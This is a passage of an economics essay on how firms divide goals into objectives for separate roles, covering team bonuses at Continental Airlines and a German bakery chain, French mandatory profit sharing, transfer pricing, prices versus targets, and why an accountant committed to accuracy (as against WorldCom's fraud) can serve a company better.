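Continental Airlines' experience suggests that free-riding is less severe in practice than in the arithmetic, which implies that a company-wide bonus should have almost no effect in a large company. In 1994 Continental had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten American airlines that reported their delays to the Department of Transportation. From February 1995 it promised each full-time employee $65 for every month it ranked in the top five. According to Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, the staff earned the bonus in ten of the first twelve months.

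Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that Continental's bonus scheme raised the performance of the 35,000 hourly employees it covered, despite the apparent threat of free-riding. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have been convincing, because Continental had also lengthened the time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. According to the 2000 version of the study, they instead compared the change at airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with the change at airports where they were not, which removes the effect of anything that changed equally at both.

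Forbes and colleagues found evidence of the bonus's effect in individual flights. The department counted a flight as late if it arrived at least 15 minutes behind schedule. In the scheme's first three years, Continental planes that were on course at touchdown to be 15 to 16 minutes late took about 13% less time to reach the gate than those on course to be less than 10 minutes late. TWA, which copied the scheme in 1996, showed a similar pattern. Airlines without a bonus did not, and neither did three airlines that later offered one for ranking first or second, which they almost never did. Some of the improvement was misreporting, and hurrying only the planes near the cut-off is itself a distortion. Even so, some staff on the ground were evidently responding to the bonus, although one person's work could hardly affect whether it was paid.

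The Continental bonus rewarded 35,000 people for meeting an intermediate objective, punctuality, though it is often counted as a success for profit sharing. Management had already worked out how punctuality affected profit. American Banker's *Managment Tips From One Company That Almost Crashed* reports that lateness was costing the airline $6 million a month in refunds, hotel rooms and tickets on other airlines, and that the chief executive, Gordon Bethune, offered the staff half of it. A baggage handler only had to get the bags on board in time, without estimating these costs or even knowing about them.

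The bonus suited some roles better than others. In *Working Together*, a chapter of his book about the turnaround, Bethune recalls an employee who understood why pilots, gate agents and baggage handlers received the bonus, but not why reservations agents did. Bethune asked which part of his watch the employee thought it could do without. That may be a good argument that the bonus was fair, but it does not explain how a reservations agent could make a plane arrive earlier.

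### Colleagues who can see each other

Knez and Simester's explanation was *mutual monitoring*. Continental's employees worked in autonomous groups whose members could observe one another.

Repetition can make profit sharing effective. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) names two standard remedies for free-riding: the outside claimant who pays group rewards, and repeated dealings in which good behaviour today depends on what people expect tomorrow. Suppose the hundred people who divide their output equally do so every month. Each puts in an effort of 1 as long as everyone did so the month before, but if anybody ever slacks, they all go back to 1/100 for good.

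Under this arrangement, an accountant who slacks gets 0.99 instead of 0.5 in the current month, a gain of about 0.49. In every later month she gets 0.01 instead of 0.5, a loss of about 0.49. She will keep working if all the later months together matter at least as much to her as the current one. This condition is the same whether the company has two people or ten thousand.

But her colleagues have to notice that she is slacking. When one person in a hundred slacks, output falls from 100 to about 99. Nobody could detect that drop from the total if output also varies by 10 or 20 from month to month for other reasons. A loading crew of six who work side by side, however, know by the end of the shift who was missing, and can grumble, refuse favours or tell the supervisor. Mutual monitoring therefore depends on small groups whose members see each other's work, even if the bonus covers the whole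 company.

Peer pressure is also open to free-riding. A baggage handler who scolds a lazy colleague has an awkward conversation and receives only a small share of the benefit when the airline's ranking improves. Handlers may do it anyway because the colleague's laziness leaves them with more to carry, or because they resent it. Whether these motives are enough is an empirical question.

### A bonus for bakery teams

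*Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment with a team bonus in a German bakery chain of 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The chain measured each shop's sales but not each assistant's. Some of its managers had already considered a team bonus but expected free-riding to make it useless.

The researchers' 2015 working paper gives the details. They ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly chose one of each pair to get the bonus. One shop was left over and also got it, making 97 shops with the bonus and 96 without. From April to June 2014, a shop that reached its monthly sales target received €100 for its staff to share in proportion to their hours. Each percentage point above the target added €50, up to a maximum of €300. In an average shop, which sold €27,000 a month, each extra percentage point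 meant about €270 in sales and roughly €10 for each of the five or so staff.

Sales rose by about 3% compared with the other shops. Customer visits rose by nearly as much, while the amount each customer spent barely changed. The researchers concluded that the teams were serving people faster, by helping each other at the till and doing jobs like preparing sandwiches in quiet hours, so fewer customers gave up on the queue. Sales rose by 5.5% in large towns, but there was no effect in villages. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of profit. After allowing for the cost of administration and the knock-on effect on managers' bonuses, the chain was about €45,700 better off over the three months. It then extended the scheme to all its shops, and those that had not been part of it caught up with the rest.

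Friebel and colleagues found that the effect of the bonus was, if anything, stronger in larger teams. Free-riding alone would predict a weaker effect, since each member's share of the bonus is smaller. A likely reason for the result is that an assistant who works harder also makes her colleagues' effort more productive. For example, one person at the till and another fetching the bread serve a queue faster than two people who each do both. In the formula with *e* = 1/*N*, by contrast, the assistants' efforts only add up.

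Peer pressure seems to have mattered less. About 30% of the staff had "mini-jobs", a German arrangement for low-paid, tax-free work, and for tax reasons they could not receive the bonus. The effect of the bonus shrank quickly as mini-jobbers did more of a shop's work, and above a certain level it disappeared. If colleagues had been able to push mini-jobbers into working harder, their presence should not have mattered much. Knez and Simester's explanation may still be right for Continental, where everyone in a work group stood to gain, but it did not hold for bakery staff who could not receive the bonus.

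The bakery bonus did not reward profit either. It rewarded sales, which can be a bad guide to profit if people can raise them by cutting prices, staying open all night or ordering far more bread than they can sell. The assistants had little scope to do this because head office set the prices and the range of products, the supermarkets that housed most of the shops fixed the opening hours, and an automatic system handled most of the ordering. Almost the only way they could sell more was to serve customers better or faster, which was what the chain wanted.

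### Sharing profit by law

The best recent study of profit itself is *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026). Since 1967, French law has required firms above a certain size to share part of their "excess" profit with employees, meaning profit above 5% of the shareholders' book equity. The law was partly meant to raise productivity by aligning employees' interests with shareholders'. It applied to firms with more than 100 employees until 1991, when the threshold fell to 50 and many firms had to start sharing whether or not they thought it a good idea.

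The researchers compared firms that had 55 to 85 employees just before the change with larger firms (120 to 300 employees), most of which were already sharing profit, and with smaller ones (35 to 45), most of which never had to. Before 1991 all three groups had followed parallel trends. Afterwards, the newly covered firms paid their workers more, but their productivity did not change. For several measures of productivity, the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 1% in either direction. That average includes firms that had no excess profit to share, so the effect on those that did pay might be somewhat larger. The researchers also found no significant change in sick leave or in the likelihood of working extra hours.

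Firms that made payments under the scheme gave workers an average of 10.5% of their pre-tax profit, which the study argues was large enough to affect incentives. For an individual, however, the incentive was tiny. In the study's example, a firm earns a 10% return on equity and transfers 10.5% of its profit. Only half of that profit counts as excess, so the workers receive about 21% of each additional euro. Divided equally among 70 people, that is €3 each for every additional €1,000 of profit. The free-riding formula predicts hardly any extra effort at that rate. Colleagues in a firm of 70 might have made up for the weak incentive by watching one another, but they do not seem to have done so.

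Employers apparently did not expect much from profit sharing either. Before the reform, there were 22.3% more firms with 95 to 99 employees than one would otherwise expect, because firms were staying below the size at which the law required profit sharing. The excess disappeared soon after the threshold moved. Firms would have had little reason to avoid the law if profit sharing had paid for itself.

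Earlier research was more favourable. Doucouliagos, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *Is Profit Sharing Productive?*, combined 355 estimates from 56 studies and found that profit sharing was associated with higher productivity on average, especially in cooperatives and where more of the workforce was unionised. Nimier-David and colleagues put the typical earlier estimate at 3–5%. Most of those estimates come from firms that chose to share profit, perhaps because they already expected to become more productive. The French law removed that choice, which makes its effect easier to measure but perhaps less typical. Employees may take a scheme more seriously when their employer believes in it, and managers who introduce one voluntarily can also reorganise the work into small teams. The French law required only an annual payment, so it gave managers no reason to reorganise.

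## How an overall goal is divided into objectives for separate roles

Continental's managers asked their staff for punctuality, and the bakery chain asked for sales. In both companies, somebody had worked out or guessed which narrower result would bring in profit. They also had to decide how to ask for it. A superior can set a rule, a quantity, a budget or an internal price, and what the superior and the subordinate each need to know depends on the method.

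### Four ways of asking for fifteen lamps

For example, a company might have a workshop that makes garden lamps and a sales office that sells them. Making *q* lamps a day costs £*q*². The sales office has to cut its price to sell more, so selling *q* lamps brings in 60*q* − *q*² pounds after the office's own costs. The company's daily profit is therefore 60*q* − 2*q*² pounds, which is highest when 60 − 4*q* = 0, at 15 lamps. Those lamps bring in £675 and cost £225 to make, so the profit is £450.

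If headquarters knows both formulas, it can get 15 lamps out of the workshop in several ways.

| Form | Instruction to the workshop manager | What the manager has to know | What headquarters has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Keep costs down, but never make fewer than 15 lamps | Whether a plan meets the limit | Where to put the limit, and what to ask for besides |
| Target | Make 15 lamps as cheaply as possible | The cheapest way to make 15 | The best quantity |
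| Budget | Make as many lamps as possible for £225 | How to get the most out of £225 | How much to spend on lamps in total |
| Internal price | Earn as much as possible at £30 a lamp | The cost of making one more or one fewer | What one more lamp is worth to the company |

A constraint rules out some actions without ranking the rest, so it must be paired with another aim. It is useful where a yes-or-no condition is easier to check than a quantity is to measure. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby water. It is hard to measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed a certain technology.

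The accountant's objective combines three of these forms. Her balances must match the bank's (a constraint), she has to close the books by the fifth working day (a target), and she has two assistants (a budget). She doesn't need to know what the ledger is worth to the company to do any of this. Of the forms in the table, only an internal price means people have to weigh gains against costs themselves.

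### Buying and selling inside the company

Suppose headquarters makes the sales office pay the workshop £30 for each lamp and tells each manager to maximise their own division's profit. Accountants call the £30 a *transfer price*. The workshop manager maximises 30*q* − *q*² and makes 15 lamps. The sales manager maximises 60*q* − *q*² − 30*q* and also wants 15. Each division earns £225, and neither manager needs to know the other's formula.

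The classic analysis is Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). Mehafdi (1990), a thesis on transfer pricing in British companies, summarises the rule for setting a transfer price. If the product has a perfectly competitive outside market, the company should use the market price. If there is no outside market, it should use the maker's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) at the output that is best for the company as a whole. The workshop's marginal cost is 2*q*, which is £30 at 15 lamps.

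An outside market for unfinished lamps changes the right transfer price. If other firms would buy or sell any number of them at £40, the workshop should make 20, pass 10 to the sales office and sell the other 10 outside. A price of £40 leads both managers to do this, and the company earns £500.

Without that market, the workshop manager would set the price at £40 if headquarters let him. The sales office buys (60 − *p*)/2 lamps at a price of *p*, so the workshop manager has to charge 60 − 2*q* to sell *q* lamps. His profit is (60 − 2*q*)*q* − *q*², which peaks at 10 lamps and a price of £40. The workshop then earns £300 instead of £225, the sales office earns £100, and the company's profit falls from £450 to £400. If the sales manager set the price instead, she would choose £20 and output would again be 10. The company loses £50 in either case, so local profit works as an objective only when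 the managers take the price as given.

Simpler local objectives can do worse. If headquarters told the workshop manager to minimise cost per lamp, which is *q*²/*q* = *q*, he would make as few lamps as he was allowed to. At one lamp a day, the cost per lamp is £1 and the company's profit is £58. If headquarters told the sales manager to maximise revenue, and the workshop to supply whatever she ordered, she would order 30 lamps, which would bring in £900 and cost £900 to make, leaving no profit.

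Even with the right transfer price, a division's profit is a poor measure of its worth. The workshop reports a profit of £225, so headquarters might think £300 a good offer for it. But without the workshop the company would have no lamps to sell and would lose its whole £450 profit. Mehafdi describes a scheme that Ronen and McKinney proposed in 1970 to deal with this. Headquarters credits the workshop with all the revenue from the lamps and charges the sales office only what they cost to make. Each division's profit is then 60*q* − 2*q*², the same as the company's, so both managers choose 15 and both report £450. Together they report £900, which is £450 more than the company earns, and headquarters has to cover the difference with a subsidy. Critics objected that headquarters would be running the scheme, and that the workshop's profit would suffer whenever the sales office was inefficient.

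Companies also use transfer prices for other purposes, such as reducing tax. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* gives the example of Ford shipping engines from Germany to Mexico, where corporate taxes are lower. A low price on the engines would move taxable profit to Mexico, but the managers in Germany might feel cheated if their bonuses depended on their division's profit.

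### Finding the price by trial

If headquarters knows neither formula, it can announce a price, ask each manager how many lamps they would supply or take at that price, and adjust the price until the answers match. At £20 the workshop manager offers 10 lamps and the sales manager wants 20, so headquarters raises the price. At £40 the workshop manager offers 20 and the sales manager wants 10, so headquarters lowers it. They agree only at £30. Mehafdi attributes a procedure of this kind to Gould (1964).

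How fast this works depends on how much headquarters changes the price for each missing lamp. At a price of £*p*, the shortage is 30 − *p* lamps. If headquarters adds £0.50 for each missing lamp, the price goes from £20 to £25, £27.50 and £28.75, halving the gap to £30 each time. At £2 per missing lamp, the price alternates between £20 and £40 and never settles. At £1 it reaches £30 in one step, but headquarters would have to know how both managers respond to prices to choose that figure. Mehafdi adds that the rounds take time and money, that headquarters ends up interfering in divisions it meant to leave alone, and that managers may give false answers if their rewards depend on the price.

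Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, turned a similar exchange into a method that always finishes for linear programs, which are problems where costs and benefits are proportional to quantities and the limits on those quantities are linear. A coordinator sends out prices, and the manager of each part replies with the best plan for that part at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mix of all the plans received so far, works out new prices from it and sends them out.

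Suppose that the workshop can make up to 40 lamps at a cost of £30 each, and the sales office has orders for 15 at £60 each. The company again does best by making and selling 15 lamps, for a profit of £450. Headquarters starts with a price of £20. The workshop manager would lose money on every lamp and proposes to make none, while the sales manager proposes to sell 15. The company would then have no lamps to sell, and one more would be worth £60 to it, so headquarters announces a price of £60. Now the workshop manager proposes to make 40. Headquarters mixes the workshop's two plans, taking three-eighths of 40 and five-eighths of none, which makes 15. One more lamp would now be worth only the £30 it costs to make, so headquarters announces a price of £30. Neither manager can propose anything that would improve on the mix, so the method stops.

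Dantzig and Wolfe thought that their method offered a rationale for decentralised decisions in firms. It lets headquarters find the best plan without knowing how the workshop works, but the final price does not get the workshop manager to carry out that plan. At £29 he would produce nothing, and at £31 he would produce 40. At £30 he earns nothing however many he produces, so headquarters has to give him a quantity target of 15.

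Baumol and Fabian (1964) showed that in many cases no set of prices will lead independent divisions to the best decisions for the company. *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* notes that prices alone are generally not enough in linear problems, and that Dantzig and Wolfe's coordinator also gives the divisions the weights for combining their proposed plans. It proposes giving the divisions a hierarchical ordering along with the prices, which in many problems makes the weights unnecessary and leaves managers more freedom.

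### When a target beats a price

In the original lamp example, where costs rise with output, a target of 15 and a price of £30 had the same result. Weitzman showed that this is true in general if headquarters knows the costs and benefits exactly and both have the usual curved shape. He also argued that finding the right price takes, in principle, the same knowledge as finding the right quantity, contrary to the common belief that prices need less information. The choice between a price and a target matters when headquarters has to give its instruction before it knows the costs.

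Suppose each lamp will cost either £10 more or £10 less than expected, with equal probability, making the total cost *q*² + 10*q* or *q*² − 10*q*. Only the workshop manager finds out which, and the sales office has to sell whatever he makes. With a target of 15 lamps, he makes 15 either way. With a price of £30, he makes 10 if they are expensive and 20 if they are cheap. If headquarters had known the cost, it would have wanted an average of 12.5 in the first case and 17.5 in the second. His output therefore doesn't respond to the cost under the target, and responds twice as much as it should under the price. Both methods earn £450 on average, compared with £462.50 under perfect information.

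They tie because the value of another lamp to the company falls by £2 with each lamp sold, exactly as fast as the workshop's marginal cost rises. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a target is

σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²),

where σ² is the variance of the surprise in marginal cost (here 100), *c* is how fast marginal cost rises with each unit (here 2) and *b* is how fast the value of another unit falls. The table keeps the value of 15 lamps at £675 and the value of one more at £30, and changes only *b*. It also includes the £225 budget, which Weitzman did not consider.

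| Fall in the value of another lamp, per lamp | Target of 15 | Budget of £225 | Price of £30 | If headquarters knew the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 450 | 474.3 | 475 | 475 |
| £2 | 450 | 448.7 | 450 | 462.5 |
| £6 | 450 | 397.4 | 400 | 456.3 |

In the first row, the company can sell any number of extra lamps outside at £30. The price is ideal here because only the workshop's costs matter, and the workshop manager knows them. In the last row, having the right number of lamps matters more than making them cheaply, so the target works best. The budget does about as well as the price in every row because it also lets output adjust to cost.

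Weitzman's example of a steep fall in value is the ball bearing. If a manufacturer runs short of some specialised type, the machines and materials waiting for it stand idle. If it has too many, it stores the extra ones and loses a little interest on the money spent on them. Prices are especially risky if marginal cost is also nearly flat, since a small mistake in the price then leads the producer to make far too much or far too little, as in the workshop that made either no lamps or 40.

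Prices do better when many independent units make the same thing. Suppose the company in the last row spreads its production over *n* identical workshops, each with an independent £10 surprise. The price then has an advantage of £(25 − 75/*n*), so it does £50 worse with one workshop, equally well with three and £17.50 better with ten. With more workshops, the high and low surprises partly cancel out, so the total number of lamps varies less, and the single price still shifts work to whichever workshops are cheap that day.

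The accountant's closing date resembles the ball bearing. If headquarters has to combine the ledgers of twenty offices, one missing ledger holds up the company's accounts, while one that arrives three days early can't be used until the others arrive. If headquarters instead paid her office a price for each day saved, she would close the books later in the months when closing took the most work, such as the end of the financial year. A delay might also do the most harm then. Weitzman found that targets have a further advantage over prices when costs and benefits rise together like this.

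Weitzman also observed that companies almost never set internal prices and leave the rest to profit-seeking managers. Ford and General Motors had tried limited schemes like this about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. He wrote that the price system inside firms "does not itself pass the market test", though he conceded that interactions between divisions might be the reason. Surveys that Mehafdi cites seem to contradict him. In one from 1971, 54% of 193 responding firms used market-based transfer prices. Both observations may be right, because a company can use a transfer price to calculate each division's profit and still settle the quantities in a joint plan.

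### Weak links and strong ones

The goal in the lamp example is easy to divide because the two managers affect each other only through the number of lamps. Hirshleifer similarly assumed that one division's costs did not depend on how much the other produced, and that its outside sales did not take customers from the other. According to Mehafdi, Hirshleifer found that the right transfer price lay between market price and marginal cost when divisions did compete for customers, but he could not find a solution when their costs depended on each other.

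In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. People can divide up such a system without losing much. His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Neighbouring cubicles soon reach almost the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to affect one another. Someone can therefore study one room over a short period almost as if the others did not exist, but over a longer period must take into account the other rooms' average temperatures. An accounts office is like one of these rooms if its clerks consult each other all day but send the factory only one set of figures a month.

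The earlier example of the accountant and the warehouse manager shows why weak links do so little harm. Both looked for suppliers' mistakes, and *q* measured how much their work overlapped. If each ignores the other, average profit is 250 − 200*q*. If both follow the best separate rules, it is 50 + 200/(1 + *q*). The cost of ignoring each other is the difference,

200*q*²/(1 + *q*).

At an overlap of 0.5, the loss is 33.3. At 0.1 it is 1.8, because the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the overlap. The company could then give each of them an objective that doesn't mention the other and lose little. But at 0.9 it would lose 85.3, more than half of what the best separate rules would earn.

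A company can sometimes weaken a link between roles by regrouping the work. For instance, it could put one person in charge of checking both invoices and deliveries, and that person would handle the overlap. But they would need to know what both the accountant and the warehouse manager know, which may be too much for one person. Some strong links between roles therefore remain however the company divides the work.

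In *Conformity*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2025) simulated a chain of five branches in which links of this kind made separate objectives conflict. Each branch manager faced four yes-or-no decisions and looked for improvements by changing one at a time. Head office wanted the branches to perform well and to be alike, which the researchers call *synchrony*. When the branches did not affect one another, central control achieved 85% of the best possible performance and a synchrony of 0.74, where 1 means identical branches. Managers who decided for themselves and cared only about their own branch achieved 92%, but synchrony fell to 0.26. Although the branches faced very similar conditions, their problems had several good solutions, and the managers settled on different ones.

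The researchers then made the managers care equally about their branch's performance and about resembling the colleagues they heard from. When everyone heard from one central branch, managers performed better deciding for themselves than under central control, and their synchrony was slightly higher, at 0.76. In this model the desire to conform works like an additional intermediate objective. It suits a branch manager because she can see what her colleagues do without knowing why head office wants uniformity.

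This worked less well once decisions in one branch affected results in others. Independent managers then reached a synchrony of at most 0.65 with the desire to conform, compared with 0.20 without it. Having managers draw up a shortlist for head office to choose from had improved both performance and synchrony when the branches were independent. With linked branches and no desire to conform, it lowered both in the long run, probably because managers left out options that were bad for their own branch but good for the others, so head office never saw them. The simulation assumes that communication is free and that managers care about conformity as much as about results, so it can illustrate how such a conflict arises but cannot be used to estimate its size in a real chain.

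### Objectives for people who plan one step ahead

The workshop manager could work out his best output for any objective he received. Real people often cannot, so a good objective also has to suit the way they think. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, proposed a way of calculating which subgoal to give someone who does not plan far ahead. A manager predicts how such a person would act if they pursued each possible subgoal first and the final goal afterwards, then chooses the subgoal with the highest expected score on the final goal. The worker does not have to plan the whole route to the final goal.

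The researchers tested this idea with a computer game about a farm on an alien planet. Players had 20 rounds to bring five quantities close to zero, using resources that cost money. One quantity, Crowding, grew exponentially if players left it alone. The researchers modelled a player who looks only one round ahead and does whatever most reduces the total distance to the goal in that round. Such a player has no special reason to deal with Crowding early, because the damage from ignoring it comes later. The researchers used a computer to search for the best subgoal involving two of the five quantities. The result was to bring Crowding to within 2 of zero and another quantity, Space Worms, to within 6 of 4. Simulated players scored 0.696 on average with this subgoal, compared with 0.069 when they pursued the final goal from the start.

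People gained much less from the subgoal. Of 302 participants, the 150 who received it scored 1.33 on average and the others 1.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with the subgoal used far fewer resources (494 units against 860), and more of them finished with a positive score (43% against 32%). Both of these differences were statistically significant. Singhi and colleagues call the results mixed, and point out that scores varied enormously because nobody could stop Crowding once it passed a certain level.

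As one would expect, the simulated players benefited more, since the computer had designed the subgoal for them. The participants presumably planned in different ways, and some may have spotted the danger of Crowding for themselves. A finance director faces the same difficulty when she tells a new accountant to clear all unmatched payments before starting on the monthly accounts. The instruction may help someone who would otherwise let the backlog grow, but an experienced accountant might have known which payments could safely wait.

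## Why an accountant bound to accuracy can earn the company more

An accountant produces figures that managers, banks and tax officials act on. If her efforts to increase profit make them stop trusting those figures, the company may earn less.

### Real profit and reported profit

An accountant has little influence over what the company really earns but a lot of influence over the profit it reports. If her manager tells her to raise profit, the easiest way to obey is to change the report.

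When the £4,000 bill for work on a machine is only for a repair, the whole cost belongs to this year. If the accountant instead books the work as an improvement and spreads the cost over four years, this year's reported profit rises by £3,000. But the contractor still gets £4,000, and reported profit will be £1,000 lower in each of the next three years.

The harm comes when somebody acts on the figures. Suppose the machine needs the same £4,000 repair every year, and the company could save £1,000 a year by leasing one that never needs repairing for an extra £3,000 a year. The books spread each repair over four years, so the factory manager sees repair costs of only £1,000 in the first year and £2,000 in the second. He keeps the old machine, which costs the company £2,000 more over the two years than leasing would. By the fourth year the books show the full £4,000 a year, and the accountant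 can only keep reported profit up by finding other costs to misclassify.

### WorldCom

The American telephone company WorldCom did much the same thing. In *Report of Investigation*, written for WorldCom's board, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had promised investors double-digit growth, and the entries were meant to show it. WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid to use other companies' networks. The entries were also meant to keep reported line costs at about 42% of revenue, when the actual figure was typically above 50%.

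In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom's accountants reduced reported line costs by about $3.3 billion by drawing on money set aside for expected bills. When those reserves ran low, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had them move $3.5 billion of line costs out of expenses and into assets, as in the example of the machine. WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $2.4 billion for 2001. Without the false line-cost entries, it would have reported a loss of $622 million, according to a complaint against two of the accountants by the American markets regulator, the SEC (2002). WorldCom went bankrupt within a month of disclosing the first of the entries.

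The two accountants were Betty Vinson and Troy Normand. The magazine CFO, relying largely on unnamed people close to those involved, reports that both objected in October 2000, when their boss asked them to take $828 million out of a reserve. He told them it would never happen again, and they made the entry. Both then planned to resign, but Sullivan persuaded them to stay by comparing the company to an aircraft carrier with planes in the air and saying they could leave once the planes had landed. They kept making such entries until April 2002.

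Sullivan's argument appealed to the company's survival. An accountant whose objective was profit would have had to take it seriously, while one whose objective was accuracy could have ignored it. But Vinson and Normand also had personal reasons to comply. WorldCom was one of the best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi, and Vinson earned more than her husband and provided the family's health insurance.

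Their colleagues' attitude suggests that a narrow objective is not enough by itself. Many staff, including qualified accountants, told the investigators that they saw their job as simply entering numbers. That objective is narrower than maximising profit, but people can meet it perfectly while producing false accounts, because the accuracy of the accounts depends on the honesty of whoever supplies the figures. The judge who sentenced Vinson to five months in prison said that a refusal might have stopped the fraud early on, according to Fox News' *Ex-WorldCom Accountant Vinson Gets 5 Months*.

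Companies also sacrifice real profit for the sake of reported profit without breaking any law. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted to giving up long-term value to make earnings look smoother. The January 2005 version reports that most would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing the earnings that analysts expected that quarter. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, the researchers were surprised that executives preferred such measures to adjusting the accounts in ways the rules allowed. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same researchers conclude that companies destroy more value in this way than investors lost in the famous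 frauds of the time. That comparison is uncertain because it rests on what executives said about their decisions.

An accurate accountant doesn't prevent this, since she would correctly record the missing project's costs and revenues as zero. Her accuracy might even encourage it, because managers who can't alter the books have to change what the business does instead.

### A loyal accountant and a sceptical bank

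All these troubles might seem to come from making reported profit the goal. Suppose instead the manager tells the accountant to serve the company's real long-run profit, and she does so with complete loyalty.

The company wants to borrow 100 for a project that will repay either 130 or 40, with equal probability. The accountant can predict the outcome almost perfectly, but banks cannot. A bank can claim only what the project brings in, up to the amount owed, and the company keeps the rest. Several banks compete to lend, so the one that makes the loan just breaks even on average.

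If the accountant would call every project good, the bank learns nothing from her report. The average project brings in (130 + 40)/2 = 85, which is less than the loan. The bank would therefore refuse to lend even if the company offered it all the proceeds, so the company earns nothing.

If the accountant is bound to tell the truth, the bank lends only to good projects. It is confident of being repaid, so it asks for just 100, and the company keeps 30. Half the projects are good, so the company's expected gain is 15.

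A loyal accountant would still lie about a bad project. If she tells the truth, the company gets nothing. If she calls the project good and the bank believes her, the company risks none of its own money and will gain if she has misjudged the project. The bank can work this out, so it does not believe her even when she truthfully calls a project good.

Economists call this a *commitment problem*. Before anyone knows how a project will turn out, the company wants an accountant who always tells the truth, but once she has a bad project to report, it would like her to make an exception. Promising to be honest doesn't solve the problem if she would break the promise whenever lying was more profitable for the company. Either she has to value accuracy for its own sake, or the punishment for lying has to outweigh the value she places on the company's gain.

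Her honesty would matter to banks even if most projects were good. If four out of five were good, banks would lend without a reliable report, but they would ask for 115 back to cover their losses on the bad ones (0.8 × 115 + 0.2 × 40 = 100). The company would keep 15 on each good project, or 12 on average across all projects. With a truthful accountant, it would average 24.

The company also earns most here if its accountant is completely honest, though this is less obvious. In theories of *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender of a message can commit in advance to any rule for reporting, and the best rule sometimes misleads people. If the company only wanted to get as many projects funded as possible, its accountant should call all the good projects good and half the bad ones too. Out of every four projects, banks would fund two good ones and a bad one, which together would repay exactly the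 300 they had lent. But the company would have to hand over all the proceeds. If the accountant misreports a fraction *f* of the bad projects, the company's average profit is 15 − 30*f*, which is highest when she misreports none.

A more serious objection is that a company usually borrows more than once. If banks stopped lending after catching the accountant in a lie, the company would lose 15 on every future project in exchange for a slim chance of gaining 30 now. A loyal accountant at a company with a long future might therefore tell the truth purely for profit. That reason disappears when the company is close to failing and has few future loans to lose, which is when banks most need the truth. WorldCom's improper entries rose from $938 million in 1999 to $3.9 billion in 2000, as its industry declined.

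### How much a biased accountant can convey

Messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check are called *cheap talk*. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes two extremes. If the sender always wants the receiver to say yes, as the accountant does when she calls every project good, the messages convey no information. If both want the same decision in every situation, the sender can reveal everything. An accountant who cared only about profit could therefore be honest with a factory manager who shared that aim, as long as she trusted him to draw the right conclusions. She would have difficulty with readers who want something else, such as banks and tax officials.

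Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between. They showed that the sender in effect reveals only a range containing the true figure, and that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds.

For example, suppose the company will receive between £0 and £120,000 in cash next year, with every amount equally likely, and the accountant knows the amount. The bank wants to set a credit limit equal to that amount, but the company wants a limit £10,000 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the gap, in thousands of pounds, between the actual limit and the one it wants.

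If the bank took the accountant's figure at face value, she would add £10,000 to it. The bank would learn to subtract £10,000, so she would add £20,000, and so on until the exact figure meant nothing. The most she can credibly tell the bank is whether receipts will be below or above £40,000. The bank then sets the limit in the middle of the range, at £20,000 or £80,000. If receipts will be exactly £40,000, the company wants a limit of £50,000, halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which the bank chooses. With lower receipts it prefers £20,000, and with higher ones £80,000. The accountant therefore has no reason to lie about the range.

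The table gives the most informative report the bank can believe, and compares the company's average loss under that report with its average loss if the accountant had to tell the exact truth.

| Extra credit the company wants | What the accountant can credibly report | Bank's loss | Company's loss | Company's loss if she must tell the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | Below £20,000, £20,000–60,000 or above £60,000 | 200 | 225 | 25 |
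| £10,000 | Below or above £40,000 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| £30,000 | Nothing | 1,200 | 2,100 | 900 |

In every row the company would be better off with a truthful accountant, even though the bank would then always set the limit lower than the company wants. The bank allows for the accountant's bias, so the bias makes the limit less accurate without raising it on average.

Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that people passed on less information when their interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, and that average earnings were close to the prediction. But senders were consistently more truthful than they would have been if they cared only about their earnings. A company might therefore get some honesty from a profit-minded accountant simply because she dislikes lying.

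Much of what an accountant says can also be checked, so it is not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but not lie about it. An auditor can compare the ledger with the bank statement, so a false cash balance is hard to get away with. It is much harder to prove that the accountant was dishonest in estimating how many customers will fail to pay, so the bank has to rely more on her objective for that estimate.

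### A sales manager with orders not to maximise profit

Competitors may also respond to an employee's objective. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed that an owner who wants only profit may earn the most by giving a manager a different goal.

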